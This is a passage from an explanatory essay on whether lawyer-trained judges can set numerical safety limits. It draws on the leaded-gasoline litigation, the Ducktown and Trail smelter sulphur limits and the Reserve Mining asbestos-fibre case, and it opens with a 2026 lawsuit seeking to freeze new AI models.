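# Can judges set numerical safety limits for technology without technical expertise?

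## What it means for a court to set a safety number

Courts sometimes set quantitative targets for technology, which are numbers in a court order or legal rule that a party must meet. For example, a judge may limit the tons of sulphur that a smelter emits in a day, or order a government to cut its emissions by a stated percentage. Most of these judges trained as lawyers, and legal scholars have argued for decades over whether they can choose such numbers well and what help they need. The question has become topical again because in November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

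### Four tasks inside one number

When people speak of a court "setting a target", they usually conflate four tasks: finding the facts about harm, deciding how much risk is acceptable, choosing the figure, and supervising compliance. A dispute over lead in American gasoline illustrates all four, although an agency rather than a judge chose the number.

Refiners began adding lead compounds to gasoline in 1923 to raise its octane rating. In 1970 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps, over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Additive manufacturers sued. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the limit by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

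The facts about lead's harm were a matter for chemists and epidemiologists. Clinical symptoms of lead poisoning generally appear at 80 to 100 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, but sometimes at 50 or 60. Most people took in more lead from food than from air, and some children ate old paint. Lead in the blood is the same whatever its source, so nobody could tell by examining a patient how much of it came from exhaust.

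Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgment. The agency treated 40 micrograms as the level above which people should avoid further exposure, while conceding that this figure "does not represent a sharp demarcation between health and disease". It called the choice "prudent", a judgment that blood studies alone could not settle. Choosing whether to step in at 40 or at 80 means weighing the health of city children against the costs to refiners, and someone with political or legal authority has to do that. Congress had done part of this weighing with the words "will endanger", which the court read to permit action against a significant risk before anyone had proved actual harm.

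Choosing the figure takes both kinds of competence. The agency had concluded that it could not identify the precise amount of airborne lead that endangers health, so it could not calculate a limit for gasoline from the figure of 40 micrograms in the blood. It settled on a staged reduction and delayed the timetable by a year because refiners needed the time. An earlier draft had set the final limit at 1.25 grams per gallon. The later limit of 0.5 grams allowed the same quantity of lead into the air, because the agency had switched from counting only gallons of leaded gasoline to counting all gasoline. A judge who missed the change could easily misread the later limit as much stricter.

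Supervision again involves both technical and legal work. Measuring lead requires technical expertise, but courts are good at compelling a refiner who has missed the limit to comply.

The border between the first two tasks is disputed. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, accepted that Congress had left the choice among pollution controls to the agency. But he argued that the earlier question, whether lead endangered health at all, depended only on facts, and he cited professional gamblers as people who assess risk from facts rather than hunches. He seems right that the odds of injury are a factual matter, but wrong that facts alone could settle the decision. With better data, the agency could have learned how likely injury was at 40 micrograms, but it would still have had to judge whether that likelihood was worth the cost of removing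 it.

### Courts, orders and proof

A lawsuit begins in a trial court, where a judge, sometimes with a jury, hears witnesses and decides what happened. The loser may go to an appeal court, whose judges normally work from the written record rather than hearing witnesses. They look for legal error and mostly leave the trial court's findings of fact alone. The standard of review determines how closely they examine the trial court's decision. The party who sues usually carries the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, that party must persuade the court that its account is more likely true than not, which American lawyers call proof by a preponderance of the evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses.

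An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), Abram Chayes stressed how much it differs from an award of money. Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks punishment for contempt, even if the judge was wrong to issue it. The order stays in force, and the parties can return to court to have it changed. The judge must also make an educated guess about whether a threatened harm will happen and what its consequences would be. A structural injunction goes further by changing how an institution, such as a school system or a prison, is run and keeping it under court supervision for years. Lawyers have several names for such suits, including "structural reform litigation", as Schlanger noted in *Beyond the Hero Judge* (1999).

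Some of the oldest safety orders rest on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as the right to breathable air. A court can order a defendant to stop a nuisance. But the "unreasonable" standard doesn't specify an amount, so a judge who wants to allow some smoke and forbid the rest must find a figure elsewhere. Judges often use one that a scientific body, a legislature or the defendant has already put forward.

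It is much easier for a judge to review an agency's number than to produce one. In the lead case, the appeal court had to decide whether the agency had acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, said that the court did not have to decide where the preponderance of the evidence lay, only whether a record of more than 10,000 pages contained a rational basis for the rule. He added that the court might well have upheld the opposite decision, not to regulate lead on health grounds at all. So a court that upholds a limit may be finding only that a sensible official could have picked it. A trial judge who writes a limit into an injunction must defend that figure against the alternatives.

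### Fuller, Chayes and Horowitz

The best-known argument that some problems do not belong in court comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). According to the editor's note, a first version circulated in a Harvard discussion group in 1957, so Chayes could answer it two years before it was published.

In court, Fuller says, a litigant presents proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must decide on the strength of them. He tests whether a task suits a court by asking whether that participation would still be meaningful. He thinks it would not be for "polycentric", or many-centred, problems, in which the right answer for each part depends on the answers for all the others. Suppose courts had to set every price. A rise in the price of aluminium would change the demand for thirty kinds of steel and twenty kinds of plastic, and each of those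 changes would have further effects. Many people would be affected, and the court might also have to redefine who counted as an affected party for each figure it considered, because a rise of three cents a pound would have different repercussions from a rise of four cents. Fuller compares this to a spider web, where doubling the pull on one strand may snap a weak strand instead of simply doubling the tension everywhere else.

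He also gives a safety example, in which a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. The other crossings on the line are no different, so the ruling in effect requires underpasses at all of them. The blasting needed to build them might kill more people than would have died at crossings with only the old warning signs. Although the injured person and the railway argued their case properly, the court made a bad safety rule because part of the problem never came before it.

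Fuller thought courts could decide some such cases. Almost all lawsuits have some polycentric element, he wrote, and the difficulty is knowing when it predominates. He thought judges could handle a good deal of it if they treated precedents as open to revision. When there is too much for a court to handle, he saw only two suitable methods, management and contract. On this view, a judge is far better suited to set a limit on one plant's smoke, which drifts over one valley, than on something a whole economy uses.

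Chayes replied that federal trial judges were already doing what Fuller thought unsuitable, and that a theory of courts should start from that fact. In the traditional lawsuit, two private parties dispute a past event, the remedy follows from the wrong, and the court's involvement ends with the judgment. In what Chayes called public law litigation, over school segregation, prisons or the environment, many parties dispute how a public policy should work from now on, and the case centres on a decree that governs future conduct.

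The most useful part of Chayes's article for safety numbers is its account of how such decrees are made. Chayes thought that a judge in a complex case asks the parties to agree on an order, or asks one of them for a draft, rather than composing it "out of his own head". Often the defendant writes the draft, because nobody else may have both the technical background and a detailed knowledge of the institution. The parties then bargain, because each fears what the judge might impose. If bargaining fails, the judge brings in outsiders, who may be expert advisers, committees or a special master (a person the court appoints to take evidence, propose findings or oversee compliance). If Chayes is right, a judge's own ignorance of chemistry matters less than who takes part in the process and whether the judge can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

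Chayes listed six advantages of courts. The most relevant to expertise is that opposing parties have strong reasons to find information and challenge each other's, and that this information isn't first filtered through a bureaucracy's preconceptions. Judges are also fairly well insulated from narrow political pressure, they can fit a remedy to one situation and revise it later, and unlike a legislature, they must respond to a complaint. But Chayes called his article a set of preliminary hypotheses with little more than impressionistic support. He thought court-ordered redrawing of electoral districts had gone reasonably well, school desegregation had produced mixed results, and some attempts to manage state institutions looked like failures. He left open whether a "relatively unspecialized trial judge" could cope with predictive fact-finding, even with expert help.

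Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and social scientist, thought the answer was mostly no. In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), he asked whether judges are able to make policy, leaving aside whether they have the right to. Howard (1978), in *Review of "The Courts and Social Policy," by Donald L. Horowitz*, sets out the five traits of adjudication on which Horowitz's argument depends. Courts think in terms of rights and remedies, take problems piecemeal, and must wait for someone to sue. They are also poor at establishing how people and institutions generally behave, and they have no routine way of checking how a policy turned out.

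In one of the book's four case studies, a federal judge ordered the public schools of Washington, D.C., to equalise per-pupil spending on teachers' salaries. The order rested on the assumption that higher spending on teachers was associated with better results for pupils, which no social science evidence had established. School officials complied largely by moving special-subject teachers between schools, which required central control and so conflicted with the city's plans to decentralise its schools. Any regulator who sets a number runs the same risk that the regulated party will meet it without serving its purpose. An agency can reopen its rule when it notices this, but a court generally waits for someone to complain.

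Horowitz scarcely compared courts with other institutions, and reviewers criticised this weakness. Howard objected that he had left out successful judicial innovations, and that research on organisations of every kind finds the same gaps between goals and performance. The political scientist Stephen Wasby was harsher in Wasby and Johnson's *Book Reviews* (1978), saying that Horowitz had written an advocate's brief, chosen his cases to suit it, and found what he set out to find. The missing comparison matters for safety numbers because the alternative to a judge's imperfect figure may be a better one from an agency, or no figure at all. In *Decreeing Organizational Change* (1983), Horowitz added a concern that comparison would not remove, warning that courts that equip themselves to manage institutions may weaken their traditional moral function.

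### Bazelon and Leventhal on reading the science

In the lead case, a panel of three judges first struck the limit down, by two votes to one, after going through the medical studies and finding that the agency had made clear errors of judgment. The full court of nine reversed the panel. Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal agreed with the reversal, but in short separate opinions they disagreed sharply about what judges should do with such studies.

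Judge Bazelon thought judges should mostly leave safety numbers alone. Review of scientific evidence "by technically illiterate judges is dangerously unreliable", he wrote in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, because it invites judges of opposing views to reach plausible-sounding but simplistic conclusions about how much weight each study deserves. He thought courts should instead insist on a sound procedure that discloses the reasons and data, so that scientists and the public can find the mistakes.

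The other opinions in the case partly support him. Researchers in Newark had looked for a link between children's blood lead and nearby traffic. Their first paper, in May 1973, reported no statistically significant correlation. By November they had added another group of children and found a correlation. Wright counted the study as major support for the agency, while Wilkey treated the reversal as grounds for suspicion. Legal training doesn't equip a judge to decide which of them was right. But Wilkey also complained that the agency had issued its rule before outsiders could comment on the new analysis, and a judge can assess that complaint without using statistics.

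Leventhal replied that Bazelon was inviting judges to give up, and described his own position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He argued that courts have let Congress give agencies wide powers because judges check that officials use those powers rationally. A judge who does not understand the record cannot do this, and Leventhal preferred no review to a pretence of it. He thought judges needed background knowledge rather than expertise, and noted that they already learn enough technology to decide patent cases. If that proved too much to ask, Congress could create specialised courts. In his view, the panel had gone wrong because it misunderstood its role, not because the science was too difficult.

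Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed less than their tone suggests. Bazelon accepted that a court may sometimes find a scientific decision irrational, and Leventhal agreed that judges must uphold rational decisions they would not have made themselves. Wright's majority opinion is closer to Leventhal's view. Wright wrote that the more technical the case, the harder the court must work to understand the evidence, and that it must then step back and remember that its members are not chemists or statisticians.

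Leventhal and Bazelon, however, were both discussing a number that an agency had already produced. Leventhal remarked in passing that judges who must decide technical questions afresh have had to learn much more than reviewing judges do. Bazelon's remedy is hard to apply in such cases. In a nuisance suit, there may have been no rulemaking, and so no agency procedure for the judge to review. The judge can appoint an expert, borrow a number or make the parties negotiate one, but must still decide whether the result is good enough to put in an order.

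## Sulphur limits for smelters, 1907 to 1941

In two disputes over smelter smoke, judges had to set limits themselves, with no agency's figure to review. In both, sulphur dioxide, a gas that kills crops and trees, was drifting across a border. The U.S. Supreme Court set daily limits in tons in 1915, using one year's production records, then sent a chemist to see how well the limits worked. A tribunal for the United States and Canada had scientists study the smoke for more than two years before it settled its limits in 1941.

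### An injunction without a number

In the Ducktown Basin of south-eastern Tennessee, two companies smelted copper ore that was about 20 percent sulphur. The Tennessee Copper Company, which was much larger, was half a mile from the Georgia line, and the Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Company was about two and a half miles from it. *Ducktown Smoke*, by the historian Duncan Maysilles, describes how fumes and logging had turned more than thirty square miles of forest into bare red gullies. Georgia sued in 1904 and dropped the case when the companies agreed to stop roasting ore in open heaps. The companies switched to tall chimneys, but Georgia thought these only spread the gas further and sued again in 1905.

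*Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907) began in the Supreme Court because a state was suing, so the Court had to act as a trial court. The parties submitted affidavits (sworn written statements) instead of calling witnesses. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that this method would be unsatisfactory if the case depended on any "nice question of fact". He thought it did not, since the companies could hardly deny that their gas crossed into Georgia. He found by a preponderance of the evidence that the gas threatened forests and crops on a considerable scale. He left it to Georgia to decide whether stopping the fumes would do its own citizens more harm than good, and gave the companies' possible losses less weight than he would have in a private suit. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Georgia should win, but thought a state deserved no special treatment.

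So the court found the facts about harm, let Georgia decide how much risk was acceptable, and set no numerical limit. The companies were already building plants to turn the gas into sulphuric acid, which fertiliser makers bought. Holmes gave the companies a reasonable time to finish the plants. Georgia's attorney general, who did not want to destroy the industry, then waited three years.

By 1910 both acid plants were running, and William Bowron, an engineer working for Georgia, calculated how much sulphur they captured. According to Maysilles, Bowron found that Tennessee Copper was smelting 39,000 tons of ore a month, containing 8,775 tons of sulphur. Its acid plant captured 2,574 tons, and the other 6,201 went up the chimneys. The company had expanded so fast that it was releasing more than twice as much sulphur as in 1904, when it had captured none. It quickly settled, agreeing to run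 only as many furnaces during the growing season as its acid plant needed to work at full capacity. The Ducktown company refused to settle, and in February 1914 Georgia asked the court for a final injunction against it.

### How the court reached 20 tons

The two sides took hundreds of depositions. A University of Tennessee botanist testifying for the company and federal forest scientists testifying for the state contradicted each other about the damage. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1915), Justice James McReynolds complained that the evidence did not accurately establish the volume or character of the fumes from either smelter. He dealt with these gaps by placing the burden of proof on the Ducktown company, because it had asked for a chance to show that conditions had changed since 1907. The company lost after failing to disclose its results fully.

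McReynolds then worked from the company's output in 1913, when it smelted 152,249 tons of ore and 13,102 tons of sulphur escaped, an average of just under 36 tons a day. He used shipments of matte, the partly refined copper that the smelter sold, to estimate how much escaped in July, when crops were growing. July's shipments were about 7 percent of the year's total, so he assumed that 7 percent of the escaped sulphur was also released that month. That came to 917 tons, or about 30 tons a day. "This amount produced harmful results and must be diminished," he wrote.

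The court set three limits:

- No more than 45 percent of the sulphur in the ore could escape into the air.
- From April 10 to October 1, no more than 20 tons of sulphur could escape in any one day.
- During the rest of the year, the daily limit was 40 tons.

The opinion does not explain the step from 30 tons to 20. McReynolds admitted that the record made it impossible to say with certainty how large a cut Georgia needed, and wrote only that the justices were "disposed to think" these terms would be adequate. The origin of some other figures is easier to guess. The dates of the growing season match those in Tennessee Copper's agreement with Georgia. The 45 percent ceiling is close to the share of sulphur that escaped in 1913, which was about 43 percent on the court's own figures. The winter limit was also above that year's daily average. Only the summer limit was demanding, at a third below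 the estimate for July.

Limiting each day's total was sensible because, as McReynolds pointed out, one bad day could destroy vegetation over a large area while barely changing the month's average. But he had derived his starting figure from averages because he had nothing better.

Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented in one sentence, saying that the evidence did not justify "the decree limiting production as stated". Chief Justice Edward White and Holmes joined him. Holmes had written the 1907 opinion in Georgia's favour, so the three probably objected to these particular limits rather than to any injunction. The word "production" suggests that they were concerned about lost output, since unless the company captured a larger share of its sulphur, it could get from 30 tons to 20 only by smelting a third less ore. The dissenters were right that the evidence did not support 20 tons over,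 say, 25. But Georgia had established its right to relief eight years earlier, and the missing records were the company's. Setting a rough limit and having an inspector check it seems better than waiting for good data from a defendant with little reason to supply it.

### McGill's inspection and the end of the limits

The U.S. Supreme Court entered the formal decree on June 1, 1915, with the same three limits. It wanted to be "more fully informed", so it appointed John T. McGill, a chemist at Vanderbilt University, as inspector, with some of the duties of a special master. For six months he was to visit the plant at least once a fortnight, study the smoke and its effect on vegetation, and recommend what to do next. The company had to open its books to him and pay for his work, which cost it a little over $5,000. Either side could ask the court to change the order at any time.

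McGill studied production records, sampled the air and surveyed plants. Maysilles describes him and his staff chasing the smoke around the basin in a car full of collecting jars. The company mostly kept to its limits. McGill also visited land whose owners were suing over smoke and found "no visible injury of any consequence" from the Ducktown company's smelter during his inspection.

In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1916), decided on April 3, the court raised the daily limits by a quarter, to 25 tons in the growing season and 50 tons otherwise, and kept the 45 percent ceiling. It also required sworn monthly reports of each day's ore, acid and escaping sulphur, with wind, humidity, temperature and pressure at six-hour intervals. The court gave no reasons in its order for the new figures. McGill saw no serious damage under the 20-ton limit, which supports some relaxation. But he watched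 the plant for only part of one growing season, and only under that limit, so his findings can't show that 25 tons was safe.

The new limits lasted little more than two years. When the United States entered the First World War, it needed copper as well as sulphuric acid for explosives. The company's lawyer lobbied in Washington, and in May 1918 the federal government asked the court to relax the injunction. Georgia's legislature then approved a settlement, and the court accepted it. The company agreed to match its summer smelting to the capacity of its acid plant and to put $8,500 a year towards damage claims.

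| | Share of the ore's sulphur | Tons a day, growing season | Tons a day, rest of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decree of June 1915 | 45% | 20 | 40 |
| Decree of April 1916 | 45% | 25 | 50 |
| Settlement of August 1918 | no limit | 40 | no limit |

The case stayed on the court's docket for another twenty years. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co. et al* (1938), the justices vacated all their earlier orders except those about costs.

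The acid plants removed a great deal of sulphur from the air, but the court deserves only part of the credit. The threat of an injunction pushed both companies to build on a large scale, but the price of acid affected how much sulphur they captured. Bowron suspected that Tennessee Copper had kept its acid plant small to avoid flooding the fertiliser market. In 1916, when wartime demand was high, the company built another large one. The threat could also discourage investment. The Ducktown company's managers told Bowron that their English directors would not pay to finish some half-built acid chambers while the company was under threat of an injunction.

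According to Maysilles, the sulphur that still escaped held back the basin's vegetation for decades. The decree also bound only the smaller of two smelters whose smoke often mixed in the basin. This resembles the polycentric problems Fuller worried about, because the right limit for one plant depended on how much the other emitted. Maysilles concludes that the court was making rules "in a field beyond its competence". That seems a fair description of how it picked 20 tons, but less so of the whole decree, since the justices admitted what they did not know and appointed someone to find out.

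### The trial period at Trail

The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, processed lead and zinc in a gorge of the Columbia River, about seven miles from Washington State. In 1930 it emitted 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day, about nine times the Ducktown company's average in 1913. A joint US-Canadian commission proposed $350,000 in compensation for damage up to 1932. Canada eventually paid, but the United States complained that the damage was continuing. In a 1935 convention, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the two governments referred the dispute to three jurists, including a neutral chairman. Each government could name a scientist to assist the jurists. The United States chose Reginald Dean and Canada chose Robert Swain.

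The Trail Smelter Tribunal's *Trail Smelter Arbitration* contains two awards. In April 1938 the tribunal granted the United States $78,000 for damage between 1932 and October 1937, out of about $2.1 million claimed. It was not ready to set permanent limits. It had told the governments that without more time it would have to decide on "inadequate and unsatisfactory" data, and they extended its deadline to the end of 1940.

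The tribunal set temporary limits for the summer of 1938. It capped emissions at 100 tons a day during two periods of about two weeks when some crops and trees were especially sensitive. It also ordered the smelter to cut emissions to 5 tons an hour if, on a humid day, a recorder six miles downriver at Columbia Gardens showed more than one part per million of sulphur dioxide for an hour. The tribunal said that these limits would "probably" reduce the chance of injury and that it was not prepared to make them permanent.

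Meanwhile Dean and Swain, previously advisers named by the two sides, became the tribunal's technical consultants. They could tell the smelter how to operate and change their instructions whenever the data justified it. If they disagreed, the tribunal would decide. Canada paid for the work. They and a meteorologist tried several ways of running the plant until October 1940, while measuring the air with balloons, aeroplanes and ground recorders. Their final report was 374 pages long.

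On calm summer nights the gas spread out in a layer high above the valley floor. When the morning sun warmed the ground, the air began to turn over and brought the gas down along the whole valley almost at once, usually at about nine or ten o'clock. The recorders gave little or no warning, so the smelter had to cut emissions before dawn to prevent the layer from forming. In winter the gas usually drifted down the valley over several hours, so a high reading at the Columbia Gardens recorder could warn the plant in time.

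The smelter's smoke-control office had already been cutting emissions in the early morning, and the tribunal based its final rules partly on that practice. Chayes later described judges relying on defendants in a similar way to draft decrees. The consultants' measurements showed why the practice worked and when it would fail.

### One row of the final table

In March 1941 the tribunal replaced the stopgaps with two tables of maximum hourly emissions, one for the growing season and one for the rest of the year. The limits vary with the time of day, the wind and the turbulence, meaning how gusty the air is and so how quickly it disperses smoke. The consultants' team had developed an instrument to measure turbulence because observers using ordinary wind gauges could not agree on their readings.

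The strictest row in the growing season ran from 3 a.m. until three hours after sunrise. It allowed the following tons of sulphur an hour:

| Turbulence reading over half an hour | Wind not favourable | Wind favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (0 to 74) | 0 | 2 |
| Fair (75 to 149) | 4 | 4 |
| Good (150 to 349) | 4 | 6 |
| Excellent (350 or more) | 6 | 6 |

A wind counted as favourable if it blew at five miles an hour or more, had lasted half an hour, and did not come from the arc running from north through west to south-west.

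Suppose the sun rises at 5 a.m., so that this row applies until 8. At 4 a.m. the turbulence reading is 60 and a light breeze is coming from the west, so the limit is zero. By 6 a.m. the reading has risen to 200 with the wind still in the west, and the smelter may emit 4 tons an hour. If it starts to rain, the limit falls by 2 tons, to 2. If the Columbia Gardens recorder shows 0.3 parts per million or more for two twenty-minute periods in a row, the limit falls by 4 tons, to zero. If both happen, only the larger cut applies. At 8 a.m. the next row takes over, and if neither cut applies, the smelter may emit 9 tons an hour in the same wind and turbulence.

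Even this table contained a mistake. Seven weeks after the award, Dean and Swain wrote to the chairman that a strict reading of the zero limit would often shut down the whole smelter, because its blast furnaces and other operations always released a little gas. They had meant the limits to cover only untreated gas from the roasting plants, and the tribunal confirmed this interpretation. The two scientists had worked on the problem for years, but neither they nor the three jurists who signed the award caught the mistake before it was issued.

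### What happened to the sulphur at Trail

The largest fall in emissions came before the tribunal set its limits. The company was already running the first of three new acid units when the joint commission reported in 1931, and it later added more acid capacity and equipment to recover pure sulphur. Emissions dropped from about 10,000 tons a month in 1930 to 4,850 in 1937, although the Depression caused part of the early fall. In 1940 the smelter captured 289 of the 416 tons of sulphur that its processes turned into gas each day, or about 70 percent. As at Ducktown, the market influenced how much sulphur the company recovered.

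The experimental rules seem to have helped by changing when the smelter released gas. At Waneta, on the Canadian side of the border, sulphur dioxide exceeded half a part per million for 5 hours 40 minutes between June and September 1938. This fell to 3 hours 40 minutes in the same months of 1939 and to 40 minutes in 1940, although the smelter's total emissions rose by about a fifth that year. Three summers are too few to rule out favourable weather, but better timing should produce this pattern. The tribunal found that the United States had not proved any damage between October 1937 and October 1940.

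In making that finding, the tribunal held that one country could complain of another's fumes only if the harm was serious and shown by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the preponderance of evidence that Holmes had accepted. It did not apply the stricter standard to the limits, which it justified by saying that damage might occur without some control.

### Fixed limits and tested limits

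The Ducktown limit was quick to write and easy to enforce, because anyone could spot a breach by comparing a sworn daily total with 20 tons. But it treated 20 tons released on a windy afternoon the same as 20 tons released before dawn on a still day, although the damage could be very different. The 1916 decree required the company to record the wind, yet the limits took no account of it. The Trail limit matched the risk of damage much more closely, but the two governments had to trust hourly records kept by the smelter, and the tribunal needed nearly three years from its first award to its last.

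The tribunal also made Canada liable for damage during the trial period, while measurements were being taken, and kept a similar duty in the final award. If fumes caused damage despite full compliance with the table, Canada would still owe compensation, once the governments had arranged a way to settle claims. The smelter also had to emit less than the table permitted when prudent operation required it. This gave the smelter a reason to protect the farms as well as meet the limits, and made the empty compliance that Horowitz described less likely.

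Both sets of limits could be revised, but by different people. The Supreme Court revised its limit once after a scientific inspection, then accepted a much looser one, more because of the war than because of any new measurement. The Trail tribunal tried to leave later changes to scientists. After 1942, if the governments disagreed about an amendment, each would appoint a scientist, and those two could appoint a third to break a tie. If they could not agree on the third, the president of the American Chemical Society would choose one. A court that wants its limit to follow the evidence probably has to decide who may change it as well as how it will be tested.

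### An easy pollutant?

One objection is that sulphur was an unusually easy subject. A chemist can measure the sulphur in the ore and subtract what ends up in acid and other products, and most of the rest has gone up the chimney, so McReynolds could estimate a month's emissions from shipping records. Each case also involved only one or two smelters, and damaged leaves appeared soon after the smoke. Later nuisance suits over power plants involved many chimneys and much longer distances.

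The objection holds for measuring emissions, though even there experts could differ. Shortly after Bowron calculated that about 70 percent of Tennessee Copper's sulphur was escaping, Georgia's state chemist put the figure at 55 percent. The objection is much weaker for the harder question of how much sulphur was safe. The Supreme Court could have the emissions measured but still could not say how much sulphur Georgia's forests would tolerate. At Trail, the answer depended on air movements that nobody had properly measured, and the consultants had to develop new instruments to study them. A court facing a less familiar hazard could order the same kind of research.

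Dean and Swain could test different ways of running the smelter because a mistake might scorch a field of alfalfa, and Canada could pay for the loss. A judge cannot find the limit by running the plant and observing the damage when the first serious failure would be irreversible or too large to compensate.

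## Asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior, 1972 to 1980

Asbestos does irreversible damage of this kind. The cancers it causes are often fatal and generally appear at least 20 years after a person first breathes the fibres. In the 1970s federal judges in Minnesota had to decide whether an iron-ore plant could go on releasing very similar fibres into one town's air and several towns' drinking water, although nobody knew what amount was safe.

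### The plant and its waste

The Reserve Mining Company, owned by the steelmakers Armco and Republic, crushed a low-grade iron ore called taconite at Silver Bay, on the Minnesota shore of Lake Superior. It pulled out the iron with magnets and flushed the tailings, the rock left over, into the lake, about 67,000 tons a day. Minnesota had allowed this in 1947 on the theory that the heavy slurry would sink into a trough 900 feet deep. The federal government sued in February 1972, and three states and several environmental groups later joined it. In June 1973 the case turned from ordinary water pollution to health, when the plaintiffs argued that the ore contained a mineral whose fibres were practically the same as amosite, a type of asbestos.

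The plaintiffs' main medical witness, Irving Selikoff, had studied asbestos workers, who died of cancer three to four times as often as expected and of lung cancer five to eight times as often. But they had inhaled large amounts of dust. People in Silver Bay breathed far less, and people in Duluth, nearly 50 miles down the shore, were mainly swallowing the fibres.

Judge Miles Lord heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days. In his opinions in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), he found that samples of Duluth's tap water from one day in August 1973 held an average of 12.5 million fibres per litre. Seven laboratories had counted the fibres, and a single laboratory's count could be ten times higher or lower than the average. Lord accepted that a safe level might exist, but "nobody knows how much is too much".

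### What the court's own experts could measure

Lord appointed several experts to supervise studies and help him weigh the testimony. The most important was Arnold Brown, head of pathology and anatomy at the Mayo Clinic, who advised the judge and also testified as an impartial witness. His task was to assess the health question as a whole.

One study looked for fibres in tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the city's water for at least 15 years, and compared them with people from Houston, where the water contained no asbestos. Frederick Pooley, a specialist from Cardiff, found the Duluth tissue virtually free of fibres that could have come from Reserve. Before the results arrived, Selikoff had testified that if the fibres did not turn up in appreciable quantities, he would venture that the water had endangered nobody so far. After the results came in, the plaintiffs argued that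 the samples were too small to be conclusive. Lord agreed, noting that all the tissue examined might cover the blunt end of a pin. He was right about the samples, though the objection would be more convincing if the plaintiffs had pressed it before they saw the results.

The Mayo Clinic statistician William Taylor averaged airborne fibre counts from five sites in Silver Bay and got 0.0626 fibres per cubic centimetre. This was significantly higher, in the statistical sense, than the count in St. Paul, the study's control city, but the difference was not significant at two of the five sites. The experts had sampled in only four periods, two of them during or just after rain or snow, when the air holds fewer fibres than usual. Taylor warned against treating his average as typical of the whole year.

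Nobody could estimate the number of cancers from such counts. William Nicholson, a witness for the plaintiffs, assumed that a Duluth resident drank two litres of water a day with 25 million fibres in each litre. Over 18 years that comes to about 330 billion fibres, which he put at two-thirds of what an asbestos worker swallows in four years at work. The court's study had found an average concentration half as high, which would reduce the two-thirds to one-third. Paul Gross, a witness for Reserve, made a similar calculation with different assumptions and concluded that residents would have to drink water with several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure. The two experts therefore differed more than tenfold on the dose that would match a worker's exposure. Animal experiments also conflicted on whether swallowed fibres can pass through the gut wall.

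Brown said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone in Silver Bay or Duluth would get cancer, because scientists accept a cause only when chance is a very unlikely explanation. As a physician, however, he was convinced that asbestos fibres cause cancer in people, and since he knew of no safe level, he thought they should not be in the water or the air. Lord had prompted this distinction by asking whether the amount of proof needed should depend on what the proof was for. Brown's medical answer combined a fact about asbestos with a judgment about caution, and his training in pathology made him an expert only on the fact.

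### Lord closes the plant

On April 20, 1974, Lord ordered the discharges to stop at one minute past midnight. He had warned Reserve in February that the dumping would have to end, hoping it would plan to put the tailings on land. Reserve insisted it could only pipe them to the bottom of the lake, a scheme Armco had already rejected as unworkable, and did not reveal its plans for land disposal until March. On the day of the order, the chief executives of both parent companies offered a land site. Their conditions included five more years of dumping and a ruling in their favour on health. Lord concluded that they were protecting profits of about $60,000 a day, although they could afford at least $180 million for a cleaner plant.

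The closure lasted two days. On April 22 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, stayed the order, and in June it extended the stay. Relying heavily on Brown, the appeal judges said it was "simply unknown" whether the fibres would hurt anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court twice refused to lift the stay.

### Weighing probability against severity

In March 1975, all five judges who heard the full appeal in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* agreed on the result, and Judge Myron Bright wrote the opinion. He accepted that Reserve was releasing fibres that scientists could not meaningfully tell apart from amosite, and that Silver Bay's air contained more fibres than St. Paul's. But he found that the plaintiffs had not shown harm to be more likely than not, so they would have lost if they had needed to prove future cancers by that standard, which is the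 usual one in civil cases.

Bright thought the government needed to prove only a risk. Federal law let it act against water pollution that was "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and he read "endangering" to include potential harm. He drew support from Judge Skelly Wright's dissent from the panel ruling in the leaded gasoline case, which the full court had not yet reversed. Wright had argued that judges must assess the probability of a harm together with its severity, because a small chance of a grave injury may justify action when the same chance of a slight one would not.

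According to figures in Lord's opinion, Selikoff had found 356 excess deaths among 17,800 asbestos workers, or one in 50. If the drinking water carried one-hundredth of that risk, about 40 of the 200,000 people exposed would die. Neither court made this calculation, and the true risk might have been zero. But a court that waited until harm was more likely than not would have had to ignore the possibility of those deaths.

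The same weighing then helped Reserve. Bright called the probability of harm from the water low, because the evidence came from workers who had inhaled asbestos and perhaps coughed it up and swallowed it. The evidence on air was stronger, since doctors knew that inhaled asbestos causes disease. He weighed these risks against the certain loss of a plant that employed about 3,000 people. The steelworkers' union argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more surely than the water would. The tissue study suggested there was no emergency, and Reserve now offered to spend $243 million on land disposal and air filters.

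Bright therefore kept the injunction but held that Lord had abused his discretion by closing the plant at once. Reserve would get a reasonable time to move its tailings to land. If Reserve and Minnesota could not agree on a site, the plant had to close within a year of the state's final refusal. Reserve had to start reducing its air emissions immediately.

Bright criticised Lord for calling the danger "substantial" without measuring either its probability or its consequences. But Bright could not measure them either, and had to describe the probabilities in words. The balance he struck is easier to defend because a few years of construction could remove most of the hazard. Without that option, he would have had to choose between a certain loss and a possible catastrophe of unknown size.

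### St. Paul as a benchmark

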